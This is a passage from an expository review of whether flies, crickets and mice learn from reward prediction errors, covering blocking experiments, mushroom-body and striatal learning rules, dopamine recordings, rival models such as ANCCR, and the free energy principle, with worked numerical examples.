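Crickets do show blocking. Terao and colleagues gave thirsty crickets a visual pattern with water four times, then the pattern and a smell together with water four times. These crickets did not learn to prefer the smell, but crickets that had received the pattern and the water separately in the first stage did. Blocking also occurred when the order of the cues was reversed, and when the crickets received only one trial with both cues. The single-trial result counts against a rival explanation, in which animals stop paying attention to the added cue after finding that it adds no new information. They could find that out only after the first joint trial, so under this explanation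 one trial should not be enough to produce blocking.

Terao and colleagues also devised a test that needs only one cue. They injected crickets with a drug that blocks receptors for octopamine, a chemical relative of dopamine that crickets need for learning about reward, and then paired a smell with water. The crickets did not learn to approach the smell. The next day, with the drug gone, they received another pairing and still did not learn. Crickets that had received the drug but got the smell and the water at separate times on the first day learned normally. Terao and colleagues call the failure to learn on the second day *auto-blocking*. They argue that the drug stopped the crickets from acquiring the response but not the prediction, so by the next day the water was no longer surprising.

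*Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* reports the same two effects in crickets punished with salt water and given a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Competition between cues cannot explain auto-blocking, which involves only one cue. The control group makes it unlikely that the drug had a lasting effect or that the crickets had merely become used to the smell. However, both studies come from the same research group, and a cricket's reward system differs from a fly's, in which dopamine neurons convey the reward signals described above.

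Blocking does not prove that animals learn from errors either. In *Analysis of Mutants Suggests Kamin Blocking in C. elegans is Due to Interference*, Merritt, Melkis and colleagues (2019) found blocking in a worm and concluded from mutants that the worms may store a memory of the added cue but have trouble retrieving it.

The absence of blocking doesn't disprove error-based learning either. Bennett and colleagues showed that an error-based model can fail to show blocking when a mixture changes how the brain represents the first smell. *Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila* (2021) offers another explanation. If two smells activate different output neurons, and each set learns from its own error, the second smell's neurons have never learned to predict the shock. They still have a full error when both smells arrive, so they learn. This explanation keeps error correction but gives up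 the Rescorla-Wagner assumption that all the cues present share one error.

Researchers could test auto-blocking in flies by silencing dopamine neurons during training and restoring them afterwards, and the result would help distinguish the models. In the Bennett model, the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons both store the prediction and drive the response. A fly trained without dopamine should therefore form neither the prediction nor the response, and should learn normally when retrained the next day. If it failed to learn then, it would probably have stored the prediction somewhere else.

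## Can fly learning be explained without prediction error?

Fly learning levels off, as learning from reinforcement prediction errors should, but flies have not shown blocking, and only some of their dopamine neurons behave like error signals. Webb suspects that researchers have been too quick to see prediction error in the insect brain. In her review of 25 years of models, she warns that interpreting the mushroom body through an existing theory such as prediction error "might distort our perspective".

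The first computer model inspired by recordings from this system drew on a honeybee neuron that responds strongly to sugar. Researchers had suggested that the neuron responds less once the bee expects the sugar, as an error signal should. In her review, Webb found that this was a hypothesis, not a measured result. The only evidence she could find was one example recording in a later review, with no clear link to a published source.

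### Four kinds of learning rule

Webb sorts the models into four families by what changes the connection between a Kenyon cell and an output neuron. In the rules below, w is the strength of the connection, k is the Kenyon cell's activity, m is the output neuron's activity, D is the amount of dopamine and a is the learning rate.

- In Hebbian learning, a connection strengthens when the two neurons it joins are active together: change in w = a × k × m.
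- In Kandelian learning, which takes its name from Eric Kandel's work on sea slugs, dopamine strengthens the connections of whichever Kenyon cells are active, whatever the output neuron is doing: change in w = a × k × D.
- In three-factor learning, the two neurons and the dopamine neuron must all be active: change in w = a × k × m × D.
- In prediction-error learning, dopamine acts as in the Kandelian rule, but feedback from the output neurons reduces it as the prediction improves: change in w = a × k × (R − V).

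Dopamine mostly weakens these connections in flies, so the sign has to be reversed, but Webb points out that this makes little difference to models this abstract. She also complains that many papers call a rule "Hebbian" when the output neuron plays no part in it, which hides what the model assumes.

Hebbian and three-factor rules both imply that a fly whose output neurons are silent during training should learn nothing. But flies can learn under these conditions, which is strong evidence against both rules as a general account of the fly mushroom body. Locusts may be different, since experiments on them found that changes in the connections depend on the relative timing of spikes in the two connected cells.

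The Kandelian rule is harder to distinguish from the error rule. If every shock releases the same amount of dopamine, the Kandelian rule keeps changing the connection until it reaches a physical limit. Under the error rule, learning stops at a level set by the strength of the shock, and the dopamine response to the shock shrinks along the way. But one model in Webb's survey, built for hawkmoths, has no feedback and still makes each connection approach a limit set by the size of the reward, so its learning would level off in much the same way. Blocking should distinguish this model from the error rule, because in the model a well-trained cue does not reduce learning about a new one.

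### A circuit that amplifies its own teaching signal

Gkanias, McCurdy and colleagues (2022), in *An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body of Drosophila*, offer the most detailed alternative. Webb is one of the authors, so her review is not a neutral judge of it. They joined together several small circuits that earlier experiments had described, and arrived at six output neurons and six dopamine neurons. When a smell comes with shock, the circuit works as follows:

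1. Shock excites a punishment dopamine neuron, which weakens the smell's connections to an approach neuron.
2. The approach neuron normally inhibits both that dopamine neuron and an avoidance neuron. As it becomes quieter, the dopamine neuron responds more to the next shock and the avoidance neuron begins to respond to the smell.
3. The avoidance neuron excites a second dopamine neuron, which strengthens the smell's connections to a neuron that stores a long-term memory and also promotes avoidance.
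4. The long-term memory neuron excites the second dopamine neuron in return, so the memory can go on growing after the shocks have stopped.

The first dopamine neuron therefore responds more to the shock as the fly learns, whereas a neuron that signals prediction error should respond less. The release from inhibition that Huang and colleagues saw in other punishment neurons works through the same approach neuron. Gkanias and colleagues add a third kind of dopamine neuron that weakens long-term memories of the opposite value. Without these neurons, the memories in steps 3 and 4 would grow until no later experience could change them.

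Their learning rule has no error in it either:

change in w = d × (k + w − 1)

Here k is 1 if the Kenyon cell is active and 0 if it is silent, and the resting strength of the connection is 1. The number d is the net effect of dopamine, which can be negative or positive because two types of dopamine receptor have opposite effects.

| | Smell present | Smell absent |
|---|---|---|
| d is negative | The connection weakens | The connection returns towards its resting strength |
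| d is positive | The connection strengthens | The connection moves further from its resting strength |

Suppose d is −0.5 whenever the fly receives a shock. The first pairing of smell and shock changes the connection by −0.5 × (1 + 1 − 1), from 1 to 0.5. The next two pairings take it to 0.25 and 0.125. The connection has therefore weakened by a total of 0.5 after the first pairing, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the same learning curve with a learning rate of 0.5. Here the curve flattens without any neuron comparing a prediction with an outcome, because each pairing leaves less of the connection to weaken.

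The two rules differ when a shock comes without the smell. The Rescorla-Wagner rule leaves the prediction for the smell unchanged. The rule from Gkanias and colleagues changes the connection by −0.5 × (0 + 0.125 − 1), which brings it back up to about 0.56, so the fly loses much of its memory. They designed the rule this way because experiments had found that dopamine can restore connections when no smell is present. This might also help explain why flies in the experiments by Warnecke and colleagues lost some of their preference for a smell after receiving the sugar by itself.

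The circuit's simulated effects had a correlation of 0.76 with the real effects in 92 experiments in which researchers switched particular neurons on or off. This is somewhat better than the Bennett model's 0.68, although that figure covers a larger set of experiments. The rule would not produce blocking, because it changes each connection regardless of which other cues are present.

The evidence for the simulated circuit is weaker than one might infer from the correlation. Anatomists have found all 20 connections in the circuit, but experiments have established what only seven of them do. The long-term memory neurons in the simulation also became steadily more responsive to the punished smell, but recordings from real flies did not show this trend. Gkanias and colleagues suggest that the flies' earlier experiences obscured it.

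They also recorded a slight decline in the first dopamine neuron's response to shock, and left it out of the model because they attributed it to the fly getting used to being shocked. That explanation is probably right, although prediction error could also reasonably explain a decline. The response seems to have kept declining after the researchers moved the shock to the other smell, when an error signal should have risen again because the flies had no reason to expect a shock with that smell.

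Gkanias and colleagues also replaced their circuit's learning rule with a prediction-error rule. The simulated flies behaved sensibly at first, but many of their connections weakened over repeated sessions, and their neurons' responses no longer resembled the recordings. I would expect any rule to work poorly in wiring chosen to suit a different one.

In the models of Bennett and others, connections between neurons compute the prediction error. Gkanias and colleagues accept that such connections may exist alongside those they propose.

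A proposed experiment could show whether feedback in a given part of the circuit amplifies or opposes learning. A researcher would repeatedly activate one of the long-term memory neurons while the fly smells an odour, with no sugar or shock. If the neuron's response to the odour grows, its feedback amplifies learning, and if the response shrinks, the feedback opposes learning, as an error calculation requires.

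### Dopamine as the value to be learned

*Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila* provides some of the best behavioural evidence for an error rule, and also explains how flies could use such a rule without dopamine neurons that signal the error. The researchers exposed flies to a smell for a minute and gave them shocks totalling 100 volts, as one shock of 100, two of 50, four of 25 or eight of 12.5. When the shocks came towards the end of the minute, the single shock produced the strongest avoidance and the eight small ones the weakest. A simple rule that strengthens the connection at every pairing predicts roughly equal learning in all four cases. An error rule fits better because the smell continues between the small shocks, and during those gaps the fly begins to learn that the smell is harmless.

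Repeated training gave a clearer result, as flies trained with 25-volt shocks learned as much from one session as from two or four. When the shock stayed on throughout the smell, learning stopped improving after about a minute, at a level that depended on the voltage. This plateau was below the strongest avoidance flies can show, so it cannot be a general limit on learning, though the one Tully and Quinn saw could be. It is also hard to reconcile with the rule of Gkanias and colleagues, at least for a single connection, because under that rule a weak shock would eventually weaken the connection as much as a strong one.

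The prediction-error rule fitted the 28 measurements with about a tenth of the mean squared error of rules based on the timing of smell and shock. Part of that advantage came from a learning rate that jumped at the start of each shock and then decayed. When the researchers gave the timing rules the same feature, the best of them had only about twice the error of the prediction-error rule.

There are two ways the mushroom body could carry out the rule. In the error version, dopamine neurons receive excitation from the shock and inhibition from the output neurons, so they signal the difference. In the target version, they signal the value that the output neurons should learn to produce. Each connection then changes according to

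change in w = a × k × (D − wk)

where wk is what the connection currently contributes and D is the target. The output neurons also excite the dopamine neurons, which learn to predict the shock themselves. This keeps the target high when the smell comes without shock, so the memory fades more slowly.

The two versions make opposite predictions:

| | Dopamine signals the error | Dopamine signals the target |
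|---|---|---|
| Dopamine activity as the fly learns | Falls | Rises |
| Smell without shock after training | Activity drops below the resting level | Activity increases |
| Output neurons silenced during training | The fly learns more | The fly learns less |

In the error version, silencing the output neurons should increase learning, because those neurons limit it. In the target version, silencing them should reduce learning, because they help drive the dopamine neurons. One earlier study found that silencing increased learning, and another found that it reduced it. As flies learn, some neurons in the PPL1 cluster also become more active and others less. The researchers suggest that flies use both versions at once, in different neurons. If so, the two types of neuron that Huang and colleagues found to signal how bad a smell is would belong to the target version.

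In the target version, dopamine neurons do not signal the error, but the subtraction still takes place at the connection. This version therefore competes with the claim that dopamine neurons signal errors, but supports the claim that flies learn from errors. Gkanias and colleagues object that a connection could not make this comparison without information from the output neuron, yet flies can learn while output neurons are silent. *Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila* replies that changes elsewhere in the circuit might compensate.

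### What else do dopamine neurons do?

Switching on the dopamine neurons that teach a fly about smells can change its behaviour immediately, not only when it meets the smell again. Mohammad, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons that inform Drosophila olfactory memory have distinct, acute functions*, tested for this effect in flies whose reward neurons fired under red light. They lit half of a chamber and let the flies walk freely. When the light activated most of the PAM cluster, flies spent more time in the lit half, mainly because they walked more slowly there. When it activated a smaller set of PAM neurons, they tended to avoid the brightest light.

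Silencing the Kenyon cells prevented flies from forming smell memories but left the attraction intact, so the attraction did not depend on learning about a smell. Reducing dopamine production weakened the attraction by only about half, but also reducing two other chemical messengers, glutamate and octopamine, almost eliminated it. The neurons thus seem to affect behaviour through several chemicals, and a recording of their activity does not show which of them are responsible.

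Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, activated the same PAM population using the same genetic line and found the opposite. Their flies avoided the activating light, ran faster, turned more and ate less sugar. Yet in a later test, flies approached a smell that had been paired with the activation. If the light came on during the test, they avoided that smell instead.

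Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues propose that reward dopamine neurons immediately repel the fly by directly exciting the same avoidance neurons whose connections they weaken during learning. This is plausible, since Takemura and colleagues found such direct connections. But four smaller groups of PAM neurons taught attraction without repelling the flies, so the immediate effect must come from other neurons or from activating many neurons together.

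Nobody has explained why the two laboratories got opposite results. Mohammad and colleagues used fed males in straight chambers, while Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues mostly used hungry females in round ones. But the second group also saw aversion in fed females, and male flies ate less during activation, so hunger and sex are unlikely to fully explain the difference.

Whether flies avoid activation of these neurons may depend on the apparatus. Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues describe a study by Rohrsen and colleagues, from Björn Brembs's group, in which flies in a T-shaped maze avoided red light that activated the neurons. They did not avoid yellow light, which activates the neurons less well, and single flies did not avoid red light when they controlled it by their own movements in a Y-shaped maze. A neuron's effect in one task is therefore a poor guide to whether its activity is good or bad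 for the fly in general.

Dopamine neurons also change their activity when flies start or stop walking, according to recordings that Mohammad and colleagues cite. This complicates the learning experiments, because a fly that has learned to fear a smell may struggle or try to run when the smell arrives. A growing dopamine response could reflect the movement as well as the prediction. Mouse researchers have had similar disputes about movement and reward.

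### Can a mixed signal still contain an error?

A signal that varies with walking, novelty and reward can still carry an error if the circuit can separate it from the rest. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* shows how such a mixture could arise. The researchers trained a simulated mushroom body in two stages. In the first, an algorithm adjusted the wiring among the output, dopamine and feedback neurons until the network could learn new associations well. The researchers treat this stage as a stand-in for evolution and development. They then fixed that wiring and let only the connections from Kenyon cells change, as in a living fly:

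change in w = (recent D) × k − (recent k) × D

The order of smell and dopamine therefore matters, as it does in flies. The rule contains no prediction error, and the researchers did not specify what the dopamine neurons should signal.

Networks without feedback could learn that a smell brought reward, but they failed at extinction and at learning that one smell predicted another that predicted reward. In networks with feedback, some dopamine neurons responded only to reward or punishment, some to the smells that predicted them, and some became less active when an expected outcome failed to come. But the pattern that accounted for most of the variation across the 20 dopamine neurons resembled an error signal. It followed the value of the outcome and of the smell that predicted it, and changed sign when the outcome did not come.

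This is a good demonstration that a prediction error can emerge without anyone designing it, but the training goal helped produce it. The algorithm rewarded networks for reporting the correct value of each smell, whereas natural selection acts on what animals do. When networks also had to report whether a smell was new, the strongest pattern in their dopamine activity signalled novelty instead. In another version, the network learned to reach the source of a rewarded smell, and its dopamine activity varied with movement as well as reward.

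The Bennett model can be used to calculate how much a walking signal would distort learning. In the earlier example, the first shock drove the punishment neuron to 16 and the reward neuron to 12, and the prediction moved from 0 to −2. Suppose walking adds 3 to both neurons. The approach neuron's response now falls by 3.5 instead of 2, and the avoidance neuron's falls by 1.5 instead of staying the same. The prediction is the approach response minus the avoidance response, so it still moves to −2. If walking excited only the punishment neuron, the prediction would move to −3.5, and the fly would learn that the smell was worse than it was. These neurons can therefore carry a usable prediction error along with other signals, if the other signals affect both sides of the circuit about equally or something downstream removes them.

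The plateaus that depend on shock strength, and the choices of the flies studied by Rajagopalan and colleagues, are good evidence for the weaker form of the hypothesis, that flies compare outcomes with expectations. The stronger form, that the mushroom body's dopamine neurons all broadcast this comparison, is probably wrong. The intermediate position, that the error is spread across a varied population, is plausible, but almost any recording could fit it. Researchers could test it by recording many dopamine neurons at once and finding the combination whose activity best follows the error in some flies. In other flies, the activity of the same combination should then fall as they learn to expect a shock and rise again when the shock is stronger than usual, whether or not they are walking.

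## Do mammals learn from prediction errors in the same way?

The hypothesis is about brains in general, so it needs support from animals that are not close relatives of flies. Flies and mammals last shared an ancestor some 600 million years ago, so both lineages have had plenty of time to change how they learn. If both learn from reinforcement prediction errors, then either the method is very old or it evolved more than once.

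### From monkeys to mice

The idea that dopamine neurons signal these errors came from experiments in which Wolfram Schultz recorded from these neurons in the midbrains of monkeys while the monkeys received drops of fruit juice. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After a light or sound had preceded the juice many times, they fired the burst at the signal instead and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped at about the time it was due. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) recognised that this pattern matched a temporal-difference error.

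The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* notes that researchers had already linked prediction errors to octopamine in honeybees, though the evidence from bees is thin.

The recordings didn't show that the bursts cause learning. A better-than-expected reward raises the firing of dopamine neurons for only about 200 milliseconds. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (Kim, Baratta and colleagues, 2012) reported that imitating this burst in mice with a light pulse was enough to reinforce an action. Like the fly experiments, this shows that dopamine can cause learning, but not what the neurons normally signal.

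### A subtraction built into the wiring

A dopamine neuron that signals a temporal-difference error needs a source for its prediction. One candidate is the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain that receives much of the brain's dopamine and sends signals back to the dopamine neurons. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, tested one of its two main cell types, the D1 neurons, by using light to make them fire in untrained mice. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when the light came on, fired below their resting rate while it stayed on, and dipped sharply in activity when it went off.

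The temporal-difference formula gives the same pattern if the D1 neurons' activity stands for the prediction V. With a discount g of 0.9 and no reward, the error at each step is 0.9 × V(next) − V(now):

| Light on the D1 neurons | V(now) | V(next) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes on | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stays on | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Goes off | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The middle row matters most, because a circuit that only detected change would give zero there. The dopamine neurons stayed below their resting rate, and fell further when the light pulses came faster, as a discount factor below 1 requires.

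Campbell and colleagues estimated the discount factor in these neurons at 0.53 per second. At that rate, a reward five seconds away is worth only about 4% of an immediate one, which seems too steep a discount for a whole animal. They suggest that neurons with different discount factors might together produce the animal's preferences. Another laboratory estimated the factor at about 0.9.

They also trained mice by pairing an odour with light-driven dopamine release instead of water. The odour gradually came to excite the dopamine neurons, and their activity dipped when the stimulation did not come. D1 neurons also became more responsive to the odour, but the other main type, D2 neurons, did not. The learned dopamine responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water, perhaps because the stimulation was confined to one small area.

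The most persuasive experiment used real water as the reward. Campbell and colleagues trained mice to expect water after an odour, then silenced part of the striatum with a drug. Dopamine neurons responded much more to expected water and less to the odour, but their response to unexpected water barely changed. This result makes sense if that region supplies the prediction that the neurons subtract from the reward received.

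Untrained mice have the burst and dip, so natural selection appears to have built the subtraction into the wiring, and the mouse has to learn only the predictions. But the experiment made many D1 neurons fire in unison, which is unnatural. In the news report *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), the neuroscientist Kauê Costa points out that the team measured changes in the mice's facial movements, and that showing an effect on their choices would strengthen the case.

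### The rival account: looking back from the reward

Vijay Namboodiri's group in San Francisco argues that dopamine signals something other than prediction errors. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that animals learn by looking back from a reward to whatever came before it. Suppose a bell rings 100 times, food follows 10 of the rings, and the mouse gets no other food. Looking back from each meal, the mouse finds that a bell came before it 100% of the time. It can then work out how often the bell leads to food by multiplying that figure by the number of meals and dividing by the number of rings: 1 × 10 / 100 = 0.1, or 10%.

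The model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. In this model, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its cause. ANCCR reproduces blocking and other classic results, so Jeong and colleagues looked for cases where its predictions differ from those of reward prediction error.

In one test, untrained mice received drops of sugar water at random times. An error signal should shrink slightly as mice come to expect sugar in that place, but the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't slow to discover that sugar was good. In another, the researchers lengthened the delay between a tone and sugar from three seconds to nine. Under temporal-difference learning, the tone should have lost value and produced less dopamine, but the response did not change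 significantly.

Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard, which also ran the D1 experiments, has evidence pointing the other way. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), mice learned that an odour brought water 75% of the time. Some then also received water at other times without warning, while others received the same extra water after a new odour. The extra water weakened the backward link from water to the original odour equally in both groups. Yet only the mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to that odour, and their dopamine response to it fell much more than the other group's.

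Temporal-difference learning can explain this because the response to an odour reflects the *rise* in predicted reward. Unannounced water makes the time between trials more valuable, so the odour raises the prediction by less. But this explanation depends on how the model represents the time between trials. A version that ignored it predicted no change in either group, and a version that assumed mice timed the whole task perfectly predicted a drop in both.

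Namboodiri's group replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) that mice may treat two odours that both bring water as partly the same, which would protect the original one. So both models need an extra assumption to fit these data.

The reply also reports an experiment that is harder for error models to explain. Mice learned that tones A and B each brought sugar half the time. For five days they heard only A, without sugar, until they stopped responding to it. On later days they heard only B, with sugar as before. When both tones brought sugar again, these mice relearned A more slowly than B, whereas mice that had gone through ordinary extinction relearned both quickly. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, sugar after B cannot change the prediction for A, because A is absent. In ANCCR, each reward that arrives without A weakens the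 backward link to A. In a version that mixed the two kinds of trial, suppressing dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived protected the memory of A.

Warnecke and colleagues found a similar effect in flies. The effect in flies was specific to the type of reward, and Jeong and colleagues found the same in rats. If the two effects have the same cause, the Rescorla-Wagner rule is missing the same thing in both animals.

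The effect of reward timing is also hard for an error rule to explain. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice with either 60 or 600 seconds between one reward and the next cue. The 60-second group needed 94 pairings to learn and the 600-second group needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. An error rule could match this with a learning rate ten times higher in the 600-second group, but it doesn't explain why the rates would differ. ANCCR explains the difference because it ties the learning rate to the time between rewards.

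Campbell and colleagues present their wiring result as a counterpoint to these arguments from behaviour. Namboodiri told Mesa that the result does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also compares the current state with the previous one. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference errors. The two sets of findings may well be compatible. The D1 experiments are good evidence that dopamine neurons subtract an earlier signal from a later one, but they don't explain why mice forget a tone they haven't heard for days.

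### Errors about more than reward

Mammalian dopamine signals also vary between brain regions. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, measured dopamine release in four brain regions of seven mice that had learned to expect water after a tone. In two parts of the striatum, unexpected water triggered more dopamine release than expected water, and dopamine fell when expected water did not arrive. In the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, the response to water did not clearly depend on whether the mice expected it, and dopamine rose when expected water did not arrive.

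A puff of air raised dopamine in all four regions, although it made the mice lick less at the next tone. If dopamine tracked events on a single scale from bad to good, it should have fallen. Bouchard and colleagues modelled each response as a weighted sum of the reward error and the physical intensity of the event. With invented numbers, a puff with an intensity of 1 and an error of −1 would give +0.4 in a region that weights intensity at 0.7 and error at 0.3. The error had more weight in the striatum than in the other two regions. The researchers assumed that the puff was a stronger stimulus than a drop of water and that it produced a negative error. The regional differences remained when they removed the second assumption.

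Dopamine neurons can also respond when a reward changes but its value doesn't. Suppose a rat expects chocolate milk and gets vanilla milk that it likes just as much. The reinforcement prediction error is zero, but there is a sensory prediction error. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* describes experiments in which dopamine neurons in rats and humans responded to such changes. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, conclude from a review of such studies that dopamine carries much richer information than value alone. These findings support the claim that brains learn from errors but weaken the claim that they chiefly predict good and bad outcomes.

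Even errors about reward can reflect only part of what an animal predicts. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained mice to turn a wheel according to whether a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. Some mice learned to respond to the pattern on one side and turned the other way whenever they didn't see it there. They were equally accurate on both sides, but dopamine in one part of their striatum tracked only the prediction from the pattern they had learned. Similarly, one proposal for flies is that different output neurons each learn from their own error.

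### The two circuits side by side

| Role | Fly mushroom body | Mammalian striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying information about the cue | Kenyon cells | Mostly neurons in the cortex |
| Storing what the animal learned | Connections to output neurons | Connections to D1 and D2 neurons |
| Opposed outputs | Approach and avoidance neurons | D1 and D2 neurons |
| Teaching signal | Dopamine from the PAM and PPL1 clusters | Dopamine from the midbrain |
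| Main effect of dopamine on active connections | Weakens them | Strengthens those to D1 neurons |
| Feedback to dopamine neurons | From output neurons, directly or through other cells | From D1 neurons, directly or through other cells |

Reward weakens a fly's connections to avoidance neurons and strengthens a mouse's connections to D1 neurons, but either change can favour approach, so dopamine's opposite effects matter less than they seem to. The fly's approach and avoidance neurons match the mouse's D1 and D2 neurons only loosely. According to *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, D1 neurons mainly represent the best rewards that might follow a cue and D2 neurons the worst, so D2 neurons are not simply avoidance neurons.

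A more important difference may be how the circuits subtract. In Bennett's model of the fly, the connections compare a prediction with an outcome that arrives at the same time. In the mouse, the circuit compares the current prediction with the one a moment earlier, so it can produce an error when a cue appears or when a reward is overdue. Researchers could try the D1 experiment in flies by activating one output neuron in untrained animals, in steps and ramps, while recording the dopamine neurons it reaches. A burst when the activation starts and a dip when it ends would suggest that flies also compare predictions over time.

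### Inherited once or invented twice?

Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth have argued that insects and vertebrates inherited some of this machinery from their common ancestor. *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity* (Fiore, Dolan and colleagues, 2015), which Strausfeld and Hirth co-wrote, compares the insect central complex with the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. The two arise from comparable cell lineages, and related genes guide their development (summarised in *The Tiny Drosophila Melanogaster for the Biggest Answers in Huntington's Disease*).

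This argument covers the region that receives fibres from the PPM3 dopamine neurons, which gave the closest match in flies to the monkey pattern. It does not cover the mushroom body, where most of the fly evidence comes from. Perhaps the ancestor already had an error signal in the forerunner of the two structures being compared, and the mushroom body developed its own way of learning. But related genes can also build structures that later took on similar functions independently.

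Some researchers compare the mushroom body with a different part of the mammalian brain, the cerebellum, which helps to time and coordinate movement. *Circadian Clock Dysfunction and Psychiatric Disease* mentions Sarah Farris's argument that the two correspond. Their layouts are very similar. The cerebellum has a huge number of small cells that spread signals into many distinct patterns, as Kenyon cells do, and feed a much smaller number of Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell receives a teaching signal through its own climbing fibre.

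Steve Byrnes, who thinks this resemblance almost certainly evolved independently, uses it to interpret fly dopamine as a supervised teaching signal. In his view, each output neuron learns to produce roughly what its dopamine neuron signals, but earlier, so that the fly can act before the event. He leaves open whether the dopamine signals the correct output or the error. One of his examples doesn't involve reward. In one compartment, an output neuron that responds to new smells excites its own dopamine neuron, and the dopamine weakens the connections that the smell used. The response fades as the smell becomes familiar, so the circuit detects novelty.

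This reading is attractive because it explains why fly dopamine neurons are so varied, as they could be training different outputs. It also overlaps with reward prediction error, since predicting reward is itself supervised learning with a single output. The two accounts differ on whether the signals in different compartments all concern one overall value. Flies seem to use different dopamine neurons for extinction and reversal, which favours separate signals. Byrnes suspects that much of the mammalian striatum works in the same way, though he describes his evidence as indirect.

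If flies and mammals inherited error-based learning from their common ancestor, they count as one case of its evolution, and that ancestor's other descendants should show it too unless they lost it. The worm *C. elegans*, a closer relative of flies than mammals are, doesn't fit that prediction well so far, since its blocking seems to come from trouble retrieving a memory. If flies and mammals evolved error-based learning separately, the evolutionary argument is stronger, because selection produced the same method twice from different starting points. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* makes a similar point about the circuits that choose actions, suggesting that features both groups share after an estimated billion years of separation may be general principles of how evolved brains decide.

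## Does the whole path from the senses to action minimise prediction error?

A fly that predicts every shock perfectly has a reinforcement prediction error of zero, even if it stays in the tube until the shocks kill it. Another fly with the same predictions might leave as soon as it notices the smell.

A fly that always went towards the worst predicted outcome would predict just as accurately as one that avoided it, but it would walk into every shock. Models of fly learning therefore add a separate rule for choosing actions, and survival depends on that rule as much as on the predictions.

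A fly still needs the separate rule, because if it acted, as well as learned, to keep its reinforcement prediction errors small, it could prefer a certain shock to a chance of sugar. Suppose one arm always brings a shock and the other brings sugar half the time, at random. A well-trained fly predicts −1 for the first arm and is exactly right. For the second arm it predicts 0.5, receives either 1 or 0, and is wrong by 0.5 on every visit.

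People who think that action minimises prediction error mean sensory prediction error, including error in the senses that detect hunger, injury and the position of the limbs.

### Surprise and free energy

*Predictive processing* is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. Clark's *Embodied Prediction* (2015) describes an early model that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. They trained a network on patches of natural scenes, with each layer predicting the activity of the layer below. Some units came to respond strongly to a short line and weakly to a long one, as some cells in the visual cortex do. Long lines were common in the training images, so the network predicted them, and a line that stopped short produced an error.

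The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended this idea from perception to action. According to his *free energy principle*, living things act so as to keep their surprise low, where

surprise = −ln p(o)

Here o is what the animal observes and p(o) is the probability of that observation under the animal's model of the world. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Surprise in this sense means improbability, so a fish out of water is in a very surprising state whatever it feels.

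To calculate p(o) exactly, an animal would have to consider every possible cause of what it observes. *Free energy* is a more manageable substitute, and *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives it in two equivalent forms:

F = D[q(s), p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

F = D[q(s), p(s)] − average of ln p(o|s)

In these formulas, s is the hidden cause, q(s) is the animal's current guess about the cause, and p(s|o) is the best possible guess given the observation o. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is never negative. In the first form, free energy is therefore never lower than surprise, and the two are equal when the guess is as good as possible. The second form contains only quantities from the animal's own model: the probability of each cause before the observation, p(s), and the probability of the observation under each cause, p(o|s).

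For example, suppose a fly's model gives a 10% chance that a predator is near. The model also gives an 80% chance of darkness if a predator is near and a 20% chance if not. Then it gets dark. The model's overall probability of darkness was 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the surprise is −ln 0.26 ≈ 1.35.

| What the fly does | Its guess that a predator is near | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
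| Keeps its first guess | 10% | 1.35 | 1.47 |
| Revises its guess correctly | 31% | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Moves into the light and revises its guess | 3% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Perception can close the gap between free energy and surprise, but only action can reduce the surprise itself. The fly in the last row moved because its model made light more probable than darkness, and the calculation did not include how bad it is to be eaten.

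Writers on the subject often treat free energy as a sum of prediction errors. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, surprise grows with the square of the difference between the predicted and actual values. Each error also has a weight, its *precision*, which is high when the brain treats the signal as reliable.

### How a prediction could move a hand

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy gives the example of reaching for a cup of coffee in a post on The Brains Blog. Combined with the fuller account by Hohwy, in *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* (2015), it goes as follows:

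1. The hand is beside the keyboard. The brain adopts the false hypothesis that the hand is on the cup, and predicts the sensations from muscles and joints that would go with it. The error is large.
2. The brain could remove the error by accepting where the hand really is. Instead it gives the present sensations from the arm a low precision, so the evidence against the false hypothesis counts for little.
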